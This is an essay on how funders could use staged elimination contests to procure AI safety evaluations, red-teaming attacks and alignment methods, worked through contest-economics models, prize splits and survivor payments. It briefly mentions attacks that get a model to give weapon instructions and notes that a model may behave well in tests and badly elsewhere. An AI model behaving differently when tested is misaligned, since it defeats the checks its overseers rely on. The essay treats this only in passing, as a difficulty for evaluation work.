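# Designing staged elimination contests to procure AI safety evaluations and red-teaming

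## What the funder is buying and how a contest pays for it

A staged elimination contest runs in rounds, and only some contestants advance from each round to the next. The organiser makes a survivor payment to every contestant who passes a round and awards a larger final prize to those who rank highest in the last round. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran its AI Cyber Challenge this way.

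Funders of AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, could use such contests to buy safety evaluations, attacks on AI models, or alignment methods. The funder can check some of these more easily than others, which limits how it can pay for each.

### The three purchases

An attack is an input or procedure that gets an AI system to do something its developer meant to prevent, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. Red-teaming means attacking a system on behalf of its owner or funder. The funder can often check an attack by running it. A language model may answer the same input differently each time, so the funder may need to run the attack many times and set a minimum success rate. People can still disagree about whether the output is dangerous or the attack is new.

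A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system has a dangerous ability or tendency, such as the ability to break into a computer network. Running the test produces a score at once, but interpreting the score is harder. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the questions did not bring it out. To tell which, the funder needs a comparison, either with models whose abilities it already knows or with a slower and more expensive measurement.

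An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. It is the hardest of the three to check. The funder can train a model with the method and watch how it behaves, but the model may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Researchers can also plant a known fault in a model and see whether the method removes it, though faults that arise in ordinary training may differ. The funder also often cares most about future models, which nobody can test yet.

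Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, distinguish between quality that the funder can observe and quality that a court could verify. A contract can tie payment to quality only if a court could verify it. For example, a contract could include the criterion "works on this model in eight runs out of ten". Experts might recognise a good evaluation but would struggle to prove its quality to a judge. Even experts may have to wait years to tell whether an alignment method is good.

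Attacks are also unusual because the funder may be happy to receive none. The security company RSA once offered $250,000 to the first team to factor a particular 2048-bit number, because its encryption was safe only if factoring such numbers was very hard. As Maurer and Scotchmer point out, an unclaimed prize gave the company more confidence in its product. But how much confidence was justified depended on how hard people had tried to win, which the company could not see.

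### Ways to pay

| Way to pay | Who bears the risk of failure | What the funder must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Grant: money before the work | The funder | Who is likely to do good work |
| Fixed-price contract: money for an agreed delivery | The supplier, if costs rise; the funder, if it ordered the wrong thing | A detailed specification, and a suitable supplier |
| Bounty: money for each valid finding, whatever its rank | The finder, who may find nothing; the funder, whose total bill is uncertain | What counts as a valid finding, and what one is worth |
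| Single prize: money for the best entry, or the first to meet a standard | The contestants | How to recognise or rank success |
| Staged contest: money after each round | Mostly the contestants at first, then both sides | How to rank unfinished work as well as finished work |

Maurer and Scotchmer explain that grants can work, even though no court will force a researcher to deliver a discovery, because a researcher who pockets the money loses future grants. Suppose a project costs c, the grant pays G, and the researcher has λ fundable ideas a year and discounts the future at a yearly rate d. The researcher does better by doing the work if c ≤ λG/(λ + d). At a discount rate of 5%, a researcher with one idea a year will carry out a $100,000 project for a grant of $105,000, while a researcher with one idea every ten years needs $150,000. The threat of losing future grants is therefore weak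 against people who do not expect to apply again.

Fixed-price contracts have the opposite problem. According to *Strategic Innovation Through Outsourcing* (2022), a research review, scholars often advise against using them alone for innovation. The buyer has to specify its requirements in detail in advance, and the supplier, who bears the risk of rising costs, may cut quality. The funder could reimburse costs instead, but then the supplier would have little reason to save money.

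*Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement* (Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot, 2011) compares ways of paying by how precisely the funder can state its objective and how the funder and recipient share risk. It suggests grants where the objective is loose and the funder covers much of the cost. A prize needs clear winning conditions. Contestants then know what they will earn if they succeed, but they still cover their own costs if they fail.

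In *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, Terwiesch and Xu (2008) list paying only for successes as an advantage of contests for the funder. The saving is smaller than it sounds, because contestants will want compensation for the risk of failing. If one attempt in five succeeds, the reward for success has to be at least five times the cost of an attempt for anyone to try.

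A funder that cannot write down a standard for success can still promise to give the prize to the best entry. Maurer and Scotchmer note that a court then only has to check that the funder paid somebody, and a funder that must pay anyway has no reason to choose a worse entry. This could help with evaluations and alignment methods, where experts may be able to tell which of two entries is better even if they can't define "good enough". But the funder has to pay even if every entry is useless.

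An open prize also gives the funder little control over who enters. In one of Maurer and Scotchmer's examples, the prize is $100, and competing would cost one firm $60 and another $70. If both enter, each has an even chance of winning and loses money on average, so only one enters, and it may be the one with the higher cost.

When several contestants do enter, most of their work may be wasted. Chawla, Hartline and Sivan (2011), in *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests*, prove a limit on this loss for a funder that benefits only from the best submission. A well-designed contest achieves at least half of what conventional procurement would for a large family of skill distributions, and at least a quarter for others.

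A staged contest lets the funder see some work before it commits most of its money. An interviewee in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) similarly recommended that the US Department of Defense give several firms small, short contracts to build pilots, then continue with the best one or two. Paying those who survive each stage reduces the contestants' risk, but the funder has to judge early work well enough to avoid eliminating the contestant who would have done best in the end.

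### Total effort, best entry or coverage

The loss that Chawla and colleagues describe depends on what the funder wants. The funder may want the best entry, meaning the highest-quality single submission; total effort, meaning the sum of all contestants' work; or coverage, meaning the number of distinct flaws or ideas that all contestants find together. *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists further goals from the literature, including the combined effort of the top few contestants and the number of participants above some level of skill.

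Terwiesch and Xu illustrate the difference with two departments of a company. A research department would rather have one outstanding idea and 100 bad ones than 101 good ones, while a marketing department would rather have 101 good salespeople than one star and 100 poor performers. A funder looking for an alignment method is often like the research department. A developer buying attacks usually cares more about coverage, since it wants to fix every vulnerability and gains little from repeated reports of the same one. Total effort matters to a funder that wants many people to gain experience or wants to treat a lack of successful attacks as evidence of safety.

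### The basic contest model

Economists often study contests with a simple model. Contestant i puts in effort xᵢ, measured in money, and wins a prize V with probability

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

where n is the number of contestants. If nobody makes any effort, everyone has the same chance.

The exponent r measures how strongly effort affects the result. In a contest between two people, one who puts in twice as much effort as the other wins 50% of the time if r = 0, 59% if r = 0.5, 67% if r = 1 and 80% if r = 2. A low r means a lot of noise, which is the part of the outcome that does not depend on effort or ability. At r = 0 the contest is a lottery, and as r approaches infinity the contestant who puts in the most effort becomes certain to win.

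*Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes one way to justify the formula. Each contestant's performance equals effort multiplied by a random shock, and the best performance wins. If the shocks follow a particular distribution, the winning probabilities are exactly those above. In a red-teaming contest, noise could come from judges who disagree or from a model that gives different answers to the same attack. The funder can reduce this noise, for example by running each attack more times, so it partly controls r.

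Now take two equally able contestants and let r = 1. Contestant 1 expects to earn

V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁.

An extra dollar of effort raises the expected prize by V·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)². Contestant 1 keeps adding effort until this gain falls to one dollar:

V·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1.

Contestant 2 faces the same condition with x₁ in place of x₂ in the numerator. Both conditions can hold only if the two efforts are equal. Writing x for each effort gives Vx/(4x²) = 1, so each contestant spends x = V/4, a quarter of the prize.

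With a prize of $100,000, each contestant spends $25,000, wins half the time and expects a profit of $25,000. Neither can raise its expected profit by changing only its own spending. If one spent $36,000 instead, its chance of winning would rise to 59%, but its expected profit would fall to about $23,000. Cutting its spending to $16,000 would also leave an expected profit of about $23,000.

Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives each contestant's effort as r(n − 1)V/n² when the n contestants are equal and r is no greater than 1. Halving r therefore halves everyone's effort. The formula also shows how the funder's goals can conflict. The table compares two contests with the same $100,000 prize and r = 1. It assumes that each flaw takes $1,250 of effort to find, that the model has 40 flaws, and that all the noise is in the judging, so an entry's quality depends only on effort.

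| | Two contestants | Four contestants |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| Effort behind the best entry | $25,000 | $18,750 |
| Flaws each contestant finds | 20 | 15 |
| Coverage if all find the same flaws | 20 | 15 |
| Average coverage if each finds flaws independently | 30 | about 34 |

A funder that wants the most total effort prefers four contestants, and one that wants the best entry prefers two. For coverage, the best number depends on how much the contestants' findings overlap. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) finds a similar split in a model with prizes for each rank, where two contestants are best for the highest individual effort, but the best number for total effort grows with the size of the field.

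The result for the best entry is less secure than the result for total effort. If luck affects the work itself, four contestants give the funder four chances at an exceptional entry, and Terwiesch and Xu showed that this can outweigh the lower effort of each contestant. They also argued that every contestant works less as more join. Körpeoğlu and Cho found mistakes in that part of the theory and showed that some highly expert contestants may work harder when they face more rivals.

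Differences in ability can also reduce total effort. Suppose r = 1 and one of two contestants has to spend twice as much as the other to do the same work. In Corchón's equations, each spends about $22,200 for a $100,000 prize, and the weaker one wins a third of the time. Measured at the stronger contestant's costs, total effort is about $33,300, down from $50,000 when both have those costs. If two contestants have the lower costs, a third with doubled costs does best to make no effort. A contest with many entrants may therefore have only a few who do any work, although *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) notes that at least two always stay active in this model.

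The formula implies that removing one contestant does not change the relative chances of the others, an assumption that needs particular care in an elimination contest. Corchón gives a counterexample from a sports league with three teams, where team 1 wins half the time if team 3 takes part and always if it does not. The same could happen in a contest where some teams build defences and others attack them.

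### A staged contest from start to finish

The funder first chooses what to buy and which goal to pursue. It sets the budget and the number of rounds, and publishes the rules of conduct. These should cover sabotage (using resources to lower a rival's result without improving one's own), holding back (withholding finished work from an early round to use later), and whether contestants may work together.

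Next the funder decides whether to open the contest to everyone, select from applications or charge a fee. Contestants have an entry cost, such as the time to learn the rules and set up software, before they do any competitive work. In the basic model with r = 1, each of n equal contestants expects a profit of V/n² before this cost. With a $100,000 prize and a $10,000 entry cost, three contestants can each expect a small profit, but adding a fourth would give all four an expected loss.

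For the first round, the funder chooses how long contestants have, how much access they get to the AI system, and what they must submit. It then chooses the judges or automatic tests that will score the entries, and decides how often to repeat each test and how much to tell contestants about their own and their rivals' scores.

After scoring, the funder makes the cut, keeping either a fixed number of contestants or everyone above a certain score. Those it keeps form the shortlist for the next round. The funder also chooses the size of the survivor payment. Effort in the first round depends on both this payment and the final prize. Suppose four equal contestants meet in two pairs, the winner of each pair gets $20,000 and a place in the final, and the final prize is $60,000. With r = 1, each finalist spends $15,000 in the final and expects a profit of $15,000 from it. Winning the first round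 is therefore worth $35,000, the survivor payment plus that profit, and each contestant spends a quarter of this, $8,750, trying to win it.

If there are more rounds, the funder decides whether to keep the same AI system or use a new one, and whether earlier scores still count. In the last round, it can give the whole final prize to the top contestant (winner-take-all) or divide it by rank. It can also offer further work. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2021) combines a cash prize with a follow-on contract for a buyer that cannot verify research effort and does not know what it would cost to implement an idea. For example, the winner of a contest for alignment methods might get a contract to make the method work in a developer's own training process.

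Before the contest starts, the funder also has to decide who may use the losing entries. If it is buying coverage, many of the flaws it paid to find may be in those entries.

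## How many rounds to run

Adding a round reduces the number of rivals each contestant faces at a time and eliminates some contestants before they have done most of the work. This can raise or lower total effort, depending largely on how much chance affects who wins.

### Four teams and a prize of 100

Suppose four equally able teams compete for a single prize of 100 (say, $100,000). The funder can hold one round, or it can pair the teams in two semifinals and have the winners meet in a final. Teams are paid nothing for reaching the final, and their semifinal work does not count in it.

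In a single round with four teams, Corchón's formula gives each team an effort of r × 3 × 100/16, or 18.75r, so total effort is 75r. The formula holds until r reaches 4/3, where each team expects only to break even.

With two rounds, the teams have to reason backwards from the final:

1. Two finalists compete for 100. Each spends r × 100/4 = 25r, so together they spend 50r.
2. Each finalist wins half the time, so a place in the final is worth 50 − 25r.
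3. Two teams compete for that place in each semifinal. Each spends r/4 × (50 − 25r) = 12.5r − 6.25r², so the four teams together spend 50r − 25r².
4. Over both rounds, total effort is 100r − 25r².

| Total effort | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 37.5 | 75 | 90 |
| Two semifinals and a final | 43.75 | 75 | 84 |

The difference in effort between the two designs is 25r(1 − r), so two rounds draw more effort when r is below 1 and one round draws more when r is above 1. Gradstein and Konrad (1999), in *Orchestrating Rent Seeking Contests*, found this pattern when they studied how to arrange a contest to maximise effort. Stracke (2012), in *Dynamic Elimination Contests with Heterogeneous Participants*, explains why. Noise discourages finalists from putting in much effort, which makes a place in the final more valuable, so teams work harder to get there. With little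 noise, finalists put in so much effort that it offsets most of the prize's value, and teams gain little by winning a semifinal.

Gradstein and Konrad take the winning odds as given, but a funder can often reduce noise by judging more carefully. In the example, raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 in a single round adds 7.5 to total effort, while adding semifinals at r = 0.5 adds only 6.25. A funder with noisy judging should probably try to improve the judging before adding a round.

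At r = 1 the two designs draw the same total effort, but from different teams. The table below uses the same assumptions as before: the model has 40 flaws, each costs $1,250 to find, and teams search independently.

| r = 1, prize of $100,000 | One round | Two semifinals and a final |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Winner's effort | $18,750 | $31,250, of which $25,000 in the final |
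| Effort of a team that loses in the semifinal | – | $6,250 |
| Average coverage | about 34 flaws | about 36 flaws |

Rounds help a funder that wants the best entry, because the winner does more work. They also spare the losing semifinalists most of the expense. Coverage improves slightly because separate teams often find the same flaw, while a single team doesn't repeat its own findings. This gain is less certain because it assumes that a team finds its 25th flaw as easily as its first. If teams run out of ideas, four teams working to the end could find more flaws than a contest that eliminates some of them along the way.

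### Unequal teams

Stracke also compared the two designs for teams of different strength, keeping r = 1. Suppose two of the four teams are strong and the other two must spend twice as much to do the same work. In a single round, the weak teams do best to make no effort, and the strong teams spend 25 each. Semifinals give the weak teams a reason to compete, because each faces only one rival at a time. Stracke's equations give the following results, with effort measured at the strong teams' costs.

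| | Total effort | Chance that a strong team wins |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 50 | 100% |
| Each semifinal pairs a strong team with a weak one | 55 | 86% |
| The strong teams meet in one semifinal, the weak teams in the other | 58 | 67% |

The designs that draw more effort are worse at picking a strong team, and Stracke reports the same tradeoff for contests between unequal contestants more generally. A funder that wants to train many people might accept weaker selection in exchange for more effort, but one that wants a single excellent alignment method probably should not, at least if it has to pair teams without knowing which are strong.

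When teams differ, a contest with several rounds almost always draws more total effort than a single round. Stracke found one exception, in which three strong teams face a very weak team that values the prize less than about 37% as much as they do. In a single round, the weak team drops out and the strong teams compete as they would have without it, but with semifinals, one strong team meets an opponent that barely competes.

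### When contestants know only their own ability

Entrants to an open contest rarely know how good their rivals are. *Contest Architecture* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2004) therefore assumes that contestants know their own costs, but only the range of their rivals' costs and how likely each value is. It also leaves out noise, so the contestant who makes the most effort always wins.

If costs are linear, meaning that the hundredth hour of work costs as much as the first, a funder gets the most total effort by having all contestants compete in one contest for a single prize. Semifinals followed by a final produce just as much effort if the whole prize goes to the overall winner, because the most able contestant wins either way. Splitting the field into separate contests with smaller prizes and no final produces less.

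If enough contestants enter, a funder that wants the best entry should split them into two divisions and hold a final between the winners, as Moldovanu and Sela show. In a very large field, each finalist has beaten so many rivals that both almost certainly have close to the highest possible ability, and both know this. Neither can settle on a predictable effort, because the other could win by doing slightly more. With a prize of 100, each therefore chooses an effort at random between 0 and 100, and the higher of the two averages about 67. The best effort averages 60 with three divisions and three finalists, and 50 in a single contest without rounds.

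However, the two finalists spend 100 between them on average, which is the entire prize. A place in the final is then worth almost nothing, so contestants do almost no work in the first round. In the model, that round still picks the most able contestants, because without noise even a tiny difference in effort decides the result. Judges of real research could not rely on differences that small.

Costs may also be convex, meaning that each extra hour costs more than the last. Moldovanu and Sela give an example with six contestants whose costs rise with the square of their effort. One contest for the whole prize draws a total effort of 2.10, while two separate contests of three, each for half the prize, draw 2.43 in total. Splitting gives weaker contestants a better chance of winning something, so they work more. The strongest contestants work less, but the loss is smaller because their last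 hours were expensive.

Zhang (2024) concludes the opposite in *Optimal contests with incomplete information and convex effort costs*. Even with convex costs, the funder gets the most total effort from a single contest with as many entrants as possible. The disagreement comes from two assumptions.

One difference is that Moldovanu and Sela gave each contest in their example a single prize, while Zhang lets the funder choose the prize rule. Changing the prize rule is enough to reverse the result in the example. By Moldovanu and Sela's formula, one contest among all six with four equal prizes draws about 2.48, slightly more than the two separate contests. Splitting the field had helped mainly because it spread the prize money.

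The other assumption is about how costs add up over time. Suppose cost is the square of effort, so that ten units of work in one round cost 100. Now suppose a contestant does five units in each of two rounds. Moldovanu and Sela calculate each round's cost separately, so the total is 25 + 25 = 50. Zhang adds up the effort before calculating the cost, so the total is still 100. Under Moldovanu and Sela's assumption, then, an extra round lowers the cost of the same work.

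Zhang's method is usually more accurate for a research team working for months. The team's costs rise because it has to take people off other projects or uses up its best ideas, and both problems carry over into the next round. Costing each round separately suits short, intense contests with time to recover in between, such as two weekends of red-teaming. Even then, much of the saving comes from the extra time, which the funder could also provide by extending the deadline of a single round.

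Zhang's result does not settle how many rounds every funder should run. It concerns total effort, not the best entry, and it assumes the funder can choose how effort translates into a chance of winning. A funder judging alignment methods cannot simply choose to eliminate noise. If much noise remains, Gradstein and Konrad's reason for using multiple rounds still applies.

### Dropping contestants one at a time

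In the contests discussed so far, only the winner of each pair or division advances. *The Optimal Multi-Stage Contest* (Fu and Lu, 2006) considers contests in which all remaining contestants compete against each other and the funder chooses how many to keep after each round. It assumes identical contestants and the equivalent of r = 1. Places in the next round are filled one at a time, and a contestant's chance of getting each place is its share of the total effort made by contestants who don't yet have a place.

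Fu and Lu prove that every additional round raises total effort, so a funder that cares only about total effort should drop one contestant at a time. (They also find that it should put all the money into the final prize.) Their equations give these results for four teams and a prize of 100:

| Structure | Total effort |
|---|---|
| One round | 75 |
| Two separate semifinals and a final | 75 |
| One round among all four, then a final between two | 79.2 |
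| Four teams, then three, then two | 81.4 |

The first extra round adds effort worth 4.2% of the prize, and the next adds only 2.2%. With ten contestants, each extra round adds even less, since one round already draws 90% and nine rounds draw 97%. Fu and Lu acknowledge that they leave out the cost of running a round. If the prize is $100,000, going from two rounds to three adds about $2,200 of effort, which would not pay for much expert judging. Real funders eliminate more contestants per round. Fu and Lu's example is the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, which went from 195 applicants to 43 teams and then to 23 finalists.

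### Work that carries over, and effort saved for later

Fu and Lu also assume that effort counts only in the round in which a contestant makes it. This assumption fits research poorly, because a team that builds a good tool for the first round will use it again in the second.

In the earlier example of four teams in paired semifinals with r = 1, if all earlier work counts again in the final, work done early helps a team in two matches instead of one. Each team therefore does all its work before the semifinal, spending 25. Total effort rises from 75 to 100, but each team wins only a quarter of the time and so expects no profit. Even a small entry cost would keep some teams away.

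Sela (2025), in *Elimination contests with long-run efforts*, found a similar tendency to stop early in a different kind of contest, where the winner of each round takes a prize and leaves while the losers go on, as when a researcher submits a rejected paper to another journal. If five contestants compete over two rounds and their work is equally productive in both, nobody does any new work in the second round unless its prize is more than about twice the first-round prize.

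A funder that wants new work in the final may therefore have to set a new task, such as testing a different AI model in a red-teaming contest. If finalists in a contest for alignment methods only resubmit what they already have, the final is mainly a more careful judgment of first-round work. That may be useful, but the funder should not count on much extra research.

Teams behave differently when they have a fixed amount of effort to spend, such as two researchers for six months. *Early round upsets and championship blowouts* (Harbaugh and Klumpp, 2004) models a tournament with two favourites and two underdogs, where each semifinal pits a favourite against an underdog and effort left over after the tournament is worthless. A favourite expects a harder opponent in the final than in the semifinal, so it saves effort for the final. An underdog already faces a favourite in the semifinal, so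 it has less reason to save effort.

In one of their examples, a favourite gets four times as much as an underdog from each unit of effort. Favourites spend about 40% of their effort in the semifinal and underdogs about 53%, which raises the chance of an upset from 20% to 25%. Favourites who survive have more effort left for the final, so the chance that one of the two favourites wins the tournament falls only from about 90% to 88%.

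Harbaugh and Klumpp tested the idea on the US men's college basketball tournament. Until 1968, teams played the regional semifinals and finals on consecutive days. In 1969 the organisers added a rest day, which gave favourites less reason to save energy. After allowing for a long-term trend towards closer matches, Harbaugh and Klumpp found that the favourites' average winning margin in the semifinals rose by about five points. Upsets fell from 13 in the five years before the change to 8 in the five years after. Over the 17 years on either side, however, upsets rose from 28 to 39, which they attribute to the trend towards closer matches. The count of upsets is therefore weak evidence by itself.

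A funder can copy the rest day if it supplies some of the resources. For example, it could give each team a separate allowance of computing time or model access for every round and not let teams carry over what they don't use. It has less control over staff time, which a strong team will still divide between rounds as it likes.

### Evidence from the laboratory and from tennis

Economists can measure effort directly in a laboratory by giving people money to spend on winning. Sheremeta (2010), in *Experimental comparison of multi-stage and one-stage contests*, had students compete in groups of four for a prize of 120 units of experimental money. They played a single round in some periods, and two semifinals and a final in others. The rules matched the four-team example with r = 1, so the predicted total effort is 90 in both formats.

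| Average effort | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| One round, each player | 22.5 | 34.1 |
| Semifinal, each player | 7.5 | 18.9 |
| Final, each player | 30 | 47.2 |
| Total, one round | 90 | 136 |
| Total, two rounds | 90 | 170 |

In Sheremeta's experiments, two rounds drew 25% more effort than one. This seems to be partly because people give up more easily against three rivals than against one. Almost twice as many players spent nothing in the single round as in the semifinals. The semifinals also selected the keenest competitors. When a computer chose the players' semifinal efforts, so keenness no longer decided who advanced, average effort in the final fell from 47 to 35.

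Both totals were larger than the prize, so the students lost money on average. Sheremeta gave them 120 units to spend in every period, and concluded that they valued winning for its own sake. Volunteers in a red-teaming contest might also spend more than the prize is worth, but a company that has to justify its costs probably wouldn't do so for long. The experiment is decent evidence that adding rounds need not reduce effort, though the 25% gain may not hold for professional teams.

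Tennis offers evidence from professionals with large sums at stake. Brown and Minor (2011), in *Selecting the Best?*, analysed 25,758 matches from 615 men's tournaments between 2001 and 2010. Because the draw is partly random, they could compare similar matches that differed in how strong the winner's next opponent would be. The better-ranked player won about 65% of the time. This chance fell by 3.2 to 5.7 percentage points, depending on tournament size, when the likely next opponent was ranked one standard deviation better.

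Brown and Minor's explanation is that a hard match ahead makes the current one less worth winning. Both players ease off, but the stronger player eases off more, which makes the match more even. A later study of tournaments from 2004 to 2019, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Shadow Effects of Tennis Superstars* (2023), found the same effect around four dominant players: Djokovic, Nadal, Federer and Murray. When they took part, other top-20 players were more likely to lose, even in very early rounds.

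The same could happen if a leading AI company entered a safety contest. The next-best teams might put in less work from the start, and the funder might then eliminate some of them and keep weaker teams. Tennis results do not measure how hard players tried, so a funder cannot use them to estimate how much total effort it would lose.

### Cheap screening before expensive judging

These models leave out the cost of judging, which may be one of the largest costs for some purchases. Suppose 40 teams submit alignment methods. A proper test, which involves training an AI model with the method, costs $10,000, while reading the proposal and running a small trial costs $500. Testing every method properly would cost $400,000. The funder could instead screen all 40 for $20,000 and test the best eight for $80,000, which saves $300,000.

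Screening risks eliminating the best method. If this happens one time in five, screening is still worthwhile as long as the best method is worth, on average, less than $1.5 million more than the best of the eight that remain. A funder looking for a rare breakthrough might reasonably expect a larger gap, in which case it should spend more on the first round or keep more teams.

The case for screening is much weaker if a program can check each attack for a few dollars, since the funder can then test everything. Safety evaluations probably fall in between, because a funder can quickly reject questions with wrong answers but needs longer to interpret a low score.

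The number of rounds should depend partly on what tests are available. Two rounds make sense when the funder has one cheap, rough test and one expensive, accurate test. A third round is easier to justify if another test falls between them in cost and accuracy. Without one, the funder could get much of the same benefit by repeating the final test and averaging the scores.

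## How to divide the money between survivors and the winner

In the last section's four-team example, the funder saved its whole budget for the overall winner. It could instead pay something to every team that reaches the final. If the budget is fixed, these survivor payments make the contest more attractive to enter, but they shrink the final prize and so reduce the finalists' effort.

### Four teams with survivor payments

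Take the same four equally able teams in paired semifinals, with r = 1 and a budget of 100. The funder now pays each of the two finalists s, which leaves a final prize of 100 − 2s. The teams again reason backwards:

1. Each finalist spends a quarter of the final prize, 25 − s/2, so together they spend 50 − s.
2. Each finalist wins half the time and expects a profit of 25 − s/2 from the final. Adding the survivor payment makes a place in the final worth 25 + s/2.
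3. Each team spends a quarter of that in its semifinal, so the four teams together spend 25 + s/2.
4. Over both rounds, total effort is 75 − s/2.
5. A team reaches the final half the time. After paying for its semifinal work, it expects to gain a quarter of what a place in the final is worth, or 6.25 + s/8.

| Payment to each finalist | 0 | 6 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final prize | 100 | 88 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
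| First-round effort, four teams | 25 | 28 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Final effort, two teams | 50 | 44 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Total effort | 75 | 72 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Winner's effort over both rounds | 31.25 | 29 | 27.5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Expected gain of each entrant | 6.25 | 7 | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 |

In this model, the budget either covers the cost of effort or becomes the teams' profit. Raising each of the four teams' expected profit by 1 therefore reduces total effort by 4, however the funder divides the money.

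Suppose that entering costs each team 7. Without survivor payments, each team in a field of four expects to gain only 6.25 from competing, so one would do better to stay out. A payment of 10 raises the expected gain to 7.5 and makes entry worthwhile for all four. A payment of 6 would be just enough, and would reduce total effort by 3 instead of 5.

Even that payment may be too much for a fourth team. Three teams spend a total of 66.7 in a single round, or about 71 if they compete for two places in a final under the rules that Fu and Lu studied. Four teams spend at most 72 when each expects to recover its entry cost. The payment makes more sense if the fourth team is likely to have ideas the others lack.

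Entry matters even more if contestants can't vary their effort much. *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2014) covers the extreme case, in which contestants decide only whether to take part, at a fixed cost. Whatever the budget and the cost of taking part, the funder then can't do better than to give equal prizes to some number of top ranks and nothing to the rest. A red-teaming contest in which volunteers each work for one fixed weekend comes close to this case.

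### One prize or several

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between a first and a second prize. He suggested a ratio of three to one, but did not explain what the organiser wanted to achieve. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, answered the question for an organiser that wants the most total effort. In their model, as in their later work on dividing contestants into groups, contestants know only their own ability, and whoever makes the most effort wins.

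If costs are linear, a single prize is best, whatever the mix of abilities. A larger first prize makes everyone work harder, especially the most able. A larger second prize encourages weaker contestants, but the most able work less because they lose less by coming second. With linear costs, this drop in effort always outweighs the extra effort from weaker contestants.

Convex costs can reverse this result, because the most able contestants then face high costs for extra effort. In one of Moldovanu and Sela's examples, three contestants have costs that rise with the square of their effort, and the least able possible contestant has twice the costs of the most able. The best split gives about 63% to first place and 37% to second. By their formula, this draws only about 4% more total effort than a single prize, and two equal prizes do almost as well as the best split, so the exact split hardly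 matters.

Zhang found the exact condition under which winner-take-all draws the most total effort, using the same kind of contest. Let θ be the value that a contestant places on the prize, which has the same effect in the model as ability. Let a(θ) be the contestant's effort under winner-take-all, c′ the cost of one more unit of effort, and f(θ) how common each value of θ is. Zhang defines

J(θ) = θ/c′(a(θ)) − (1/f(θ)) × ∫ f(t)/c′(a(t)) dt,

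where the integral runs from θ to the highest possible value. The first term is the extra effort that contestants of ability θ make when the funder shifts a little more prize money towards them. The second term is the effort that the funder loses from everyone more able, who can now relax. Winner-take-all is best exactly when J never falls as ability rises, because money then always does the most good at the top.

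If costs rise with the square of effort and θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the condition holds for up to four contestants and fails for five or more. More generally, if the first bit of effort costs almost nothing, the condition fails in any large enough contest.

With three contestants, a single prize works better in Zhang's example, while two prizes work better in Moldovanu and Sela's. Abilities vary more widely in Zhang's example, where some contestants barely value the prize, so a second prize would draw little work from them. In Moldovanu and Sela's, a second prize can motivate even the weakest contestant. A funder that has shortlisted similar teams therefore has more reason to offer several prizes than one that lets anyone enter.

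Olszewski and Siegel (2020), in *Performance-maximizing large contests*, recommend that very large contests offer many prizes that decline gradually with rank. They assume that costs are convex and that each extra dollar of prize money is worth less to a contestant than the last. If the funder raises only the top prize, each increase adds less competition than the one before, until the money would add more competition as a second prize, then a third, and so on.

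The result could apply to an open red-teaming contest with hundreds of entrants and a funder that wants to maximize total effort. It offers little guidance for a final between a few teams. Olszewski and Siegel (2017) also warned, in an earlier draft of *Performance-Maximizing Contests*, that their method is not appropriate for designing contests to produce the single best innovation, which is often what a funder of alignment methods wants.

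### Paying teams for reaching the final

Survivor payments differ from ordinary second and third prizes because contestants earn them before the final. Moldovanu and Sela prove that such payments cannot raise total effort when costs are linear. Survivor payments can do even less good than equal prizes for the most able contestants overall, because the two most able may meet in the same semifinal. Paying everyone on a shortlist also only weakens effort in some models, including those in *When Everyone Can Submit* (2026) and *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*.

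When costs are convex, paying finalists can increase total effort. Moldovanu and Sela give an example with four contestants in two semifinals, whose costs rise with the square of their effort in each round. Total effort is 2.23 if the winner of the final gets the whole budget, and 2.66 if each finalist gets a quarter of the budget and the winner also gets the remaining half. Without a payment for finalists, a place in the final is worth almost nothing to a weak contestant, who has little hope of winning it.

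Convex costs alone don't guarantee that paying finalists will raise total effort. In the example with four equally able teams, suppose that cost again rises with the square of effort in each round. Paying each finalist a tenth of the budget then lowers total effort by about 3%, compared with 7% when costs are linear. Effort still falls because equal teams already have a good reason to compete for a place in the final. Moldovanu and Sela also count the cost of each round separately, which suits short bursts of work better than months of research, as the last section explained.

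### Why the last prize has to jump

Large survivor payments can leave finalists with little reason to work. Rosen (1986), in *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments*, studied how prizes should grow so that contestants keep trying as they advance. Winning an early round brings a better prize and the chance to win more later. Fewer later prizes remain as the final approaches, and none remain in the final, so the gap between first and second prize has to make up for the lost incentive.

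An example with eight equal teams, three knockout rounds and r = 1 shows the size of the jump. Suppose the funder wants every team to spend $10,000 on every match it plays. The following prizes achieve this:

| Result | Total prize | Increase over the previous result |
|---|---|---|
| Loses in the first round | $0 | – |
| Loses in the semifinal | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Loses in the final | $60,000 | $30,000 |
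| Wins the final | $100,000 | $40,000 |

The finalists compete for the last $40,000, so each spends a quarter of it and expects a profit of $10,000. A place in the final is therefore worth $70,000. That is $40,000 more than losing in the semifinal, so semifinalists also spend $10,000 each. The same calculation applies to the first round. If the winner got only $90,000, so that the prize money rose by the same amount each round, each finalist would spend $7,500.

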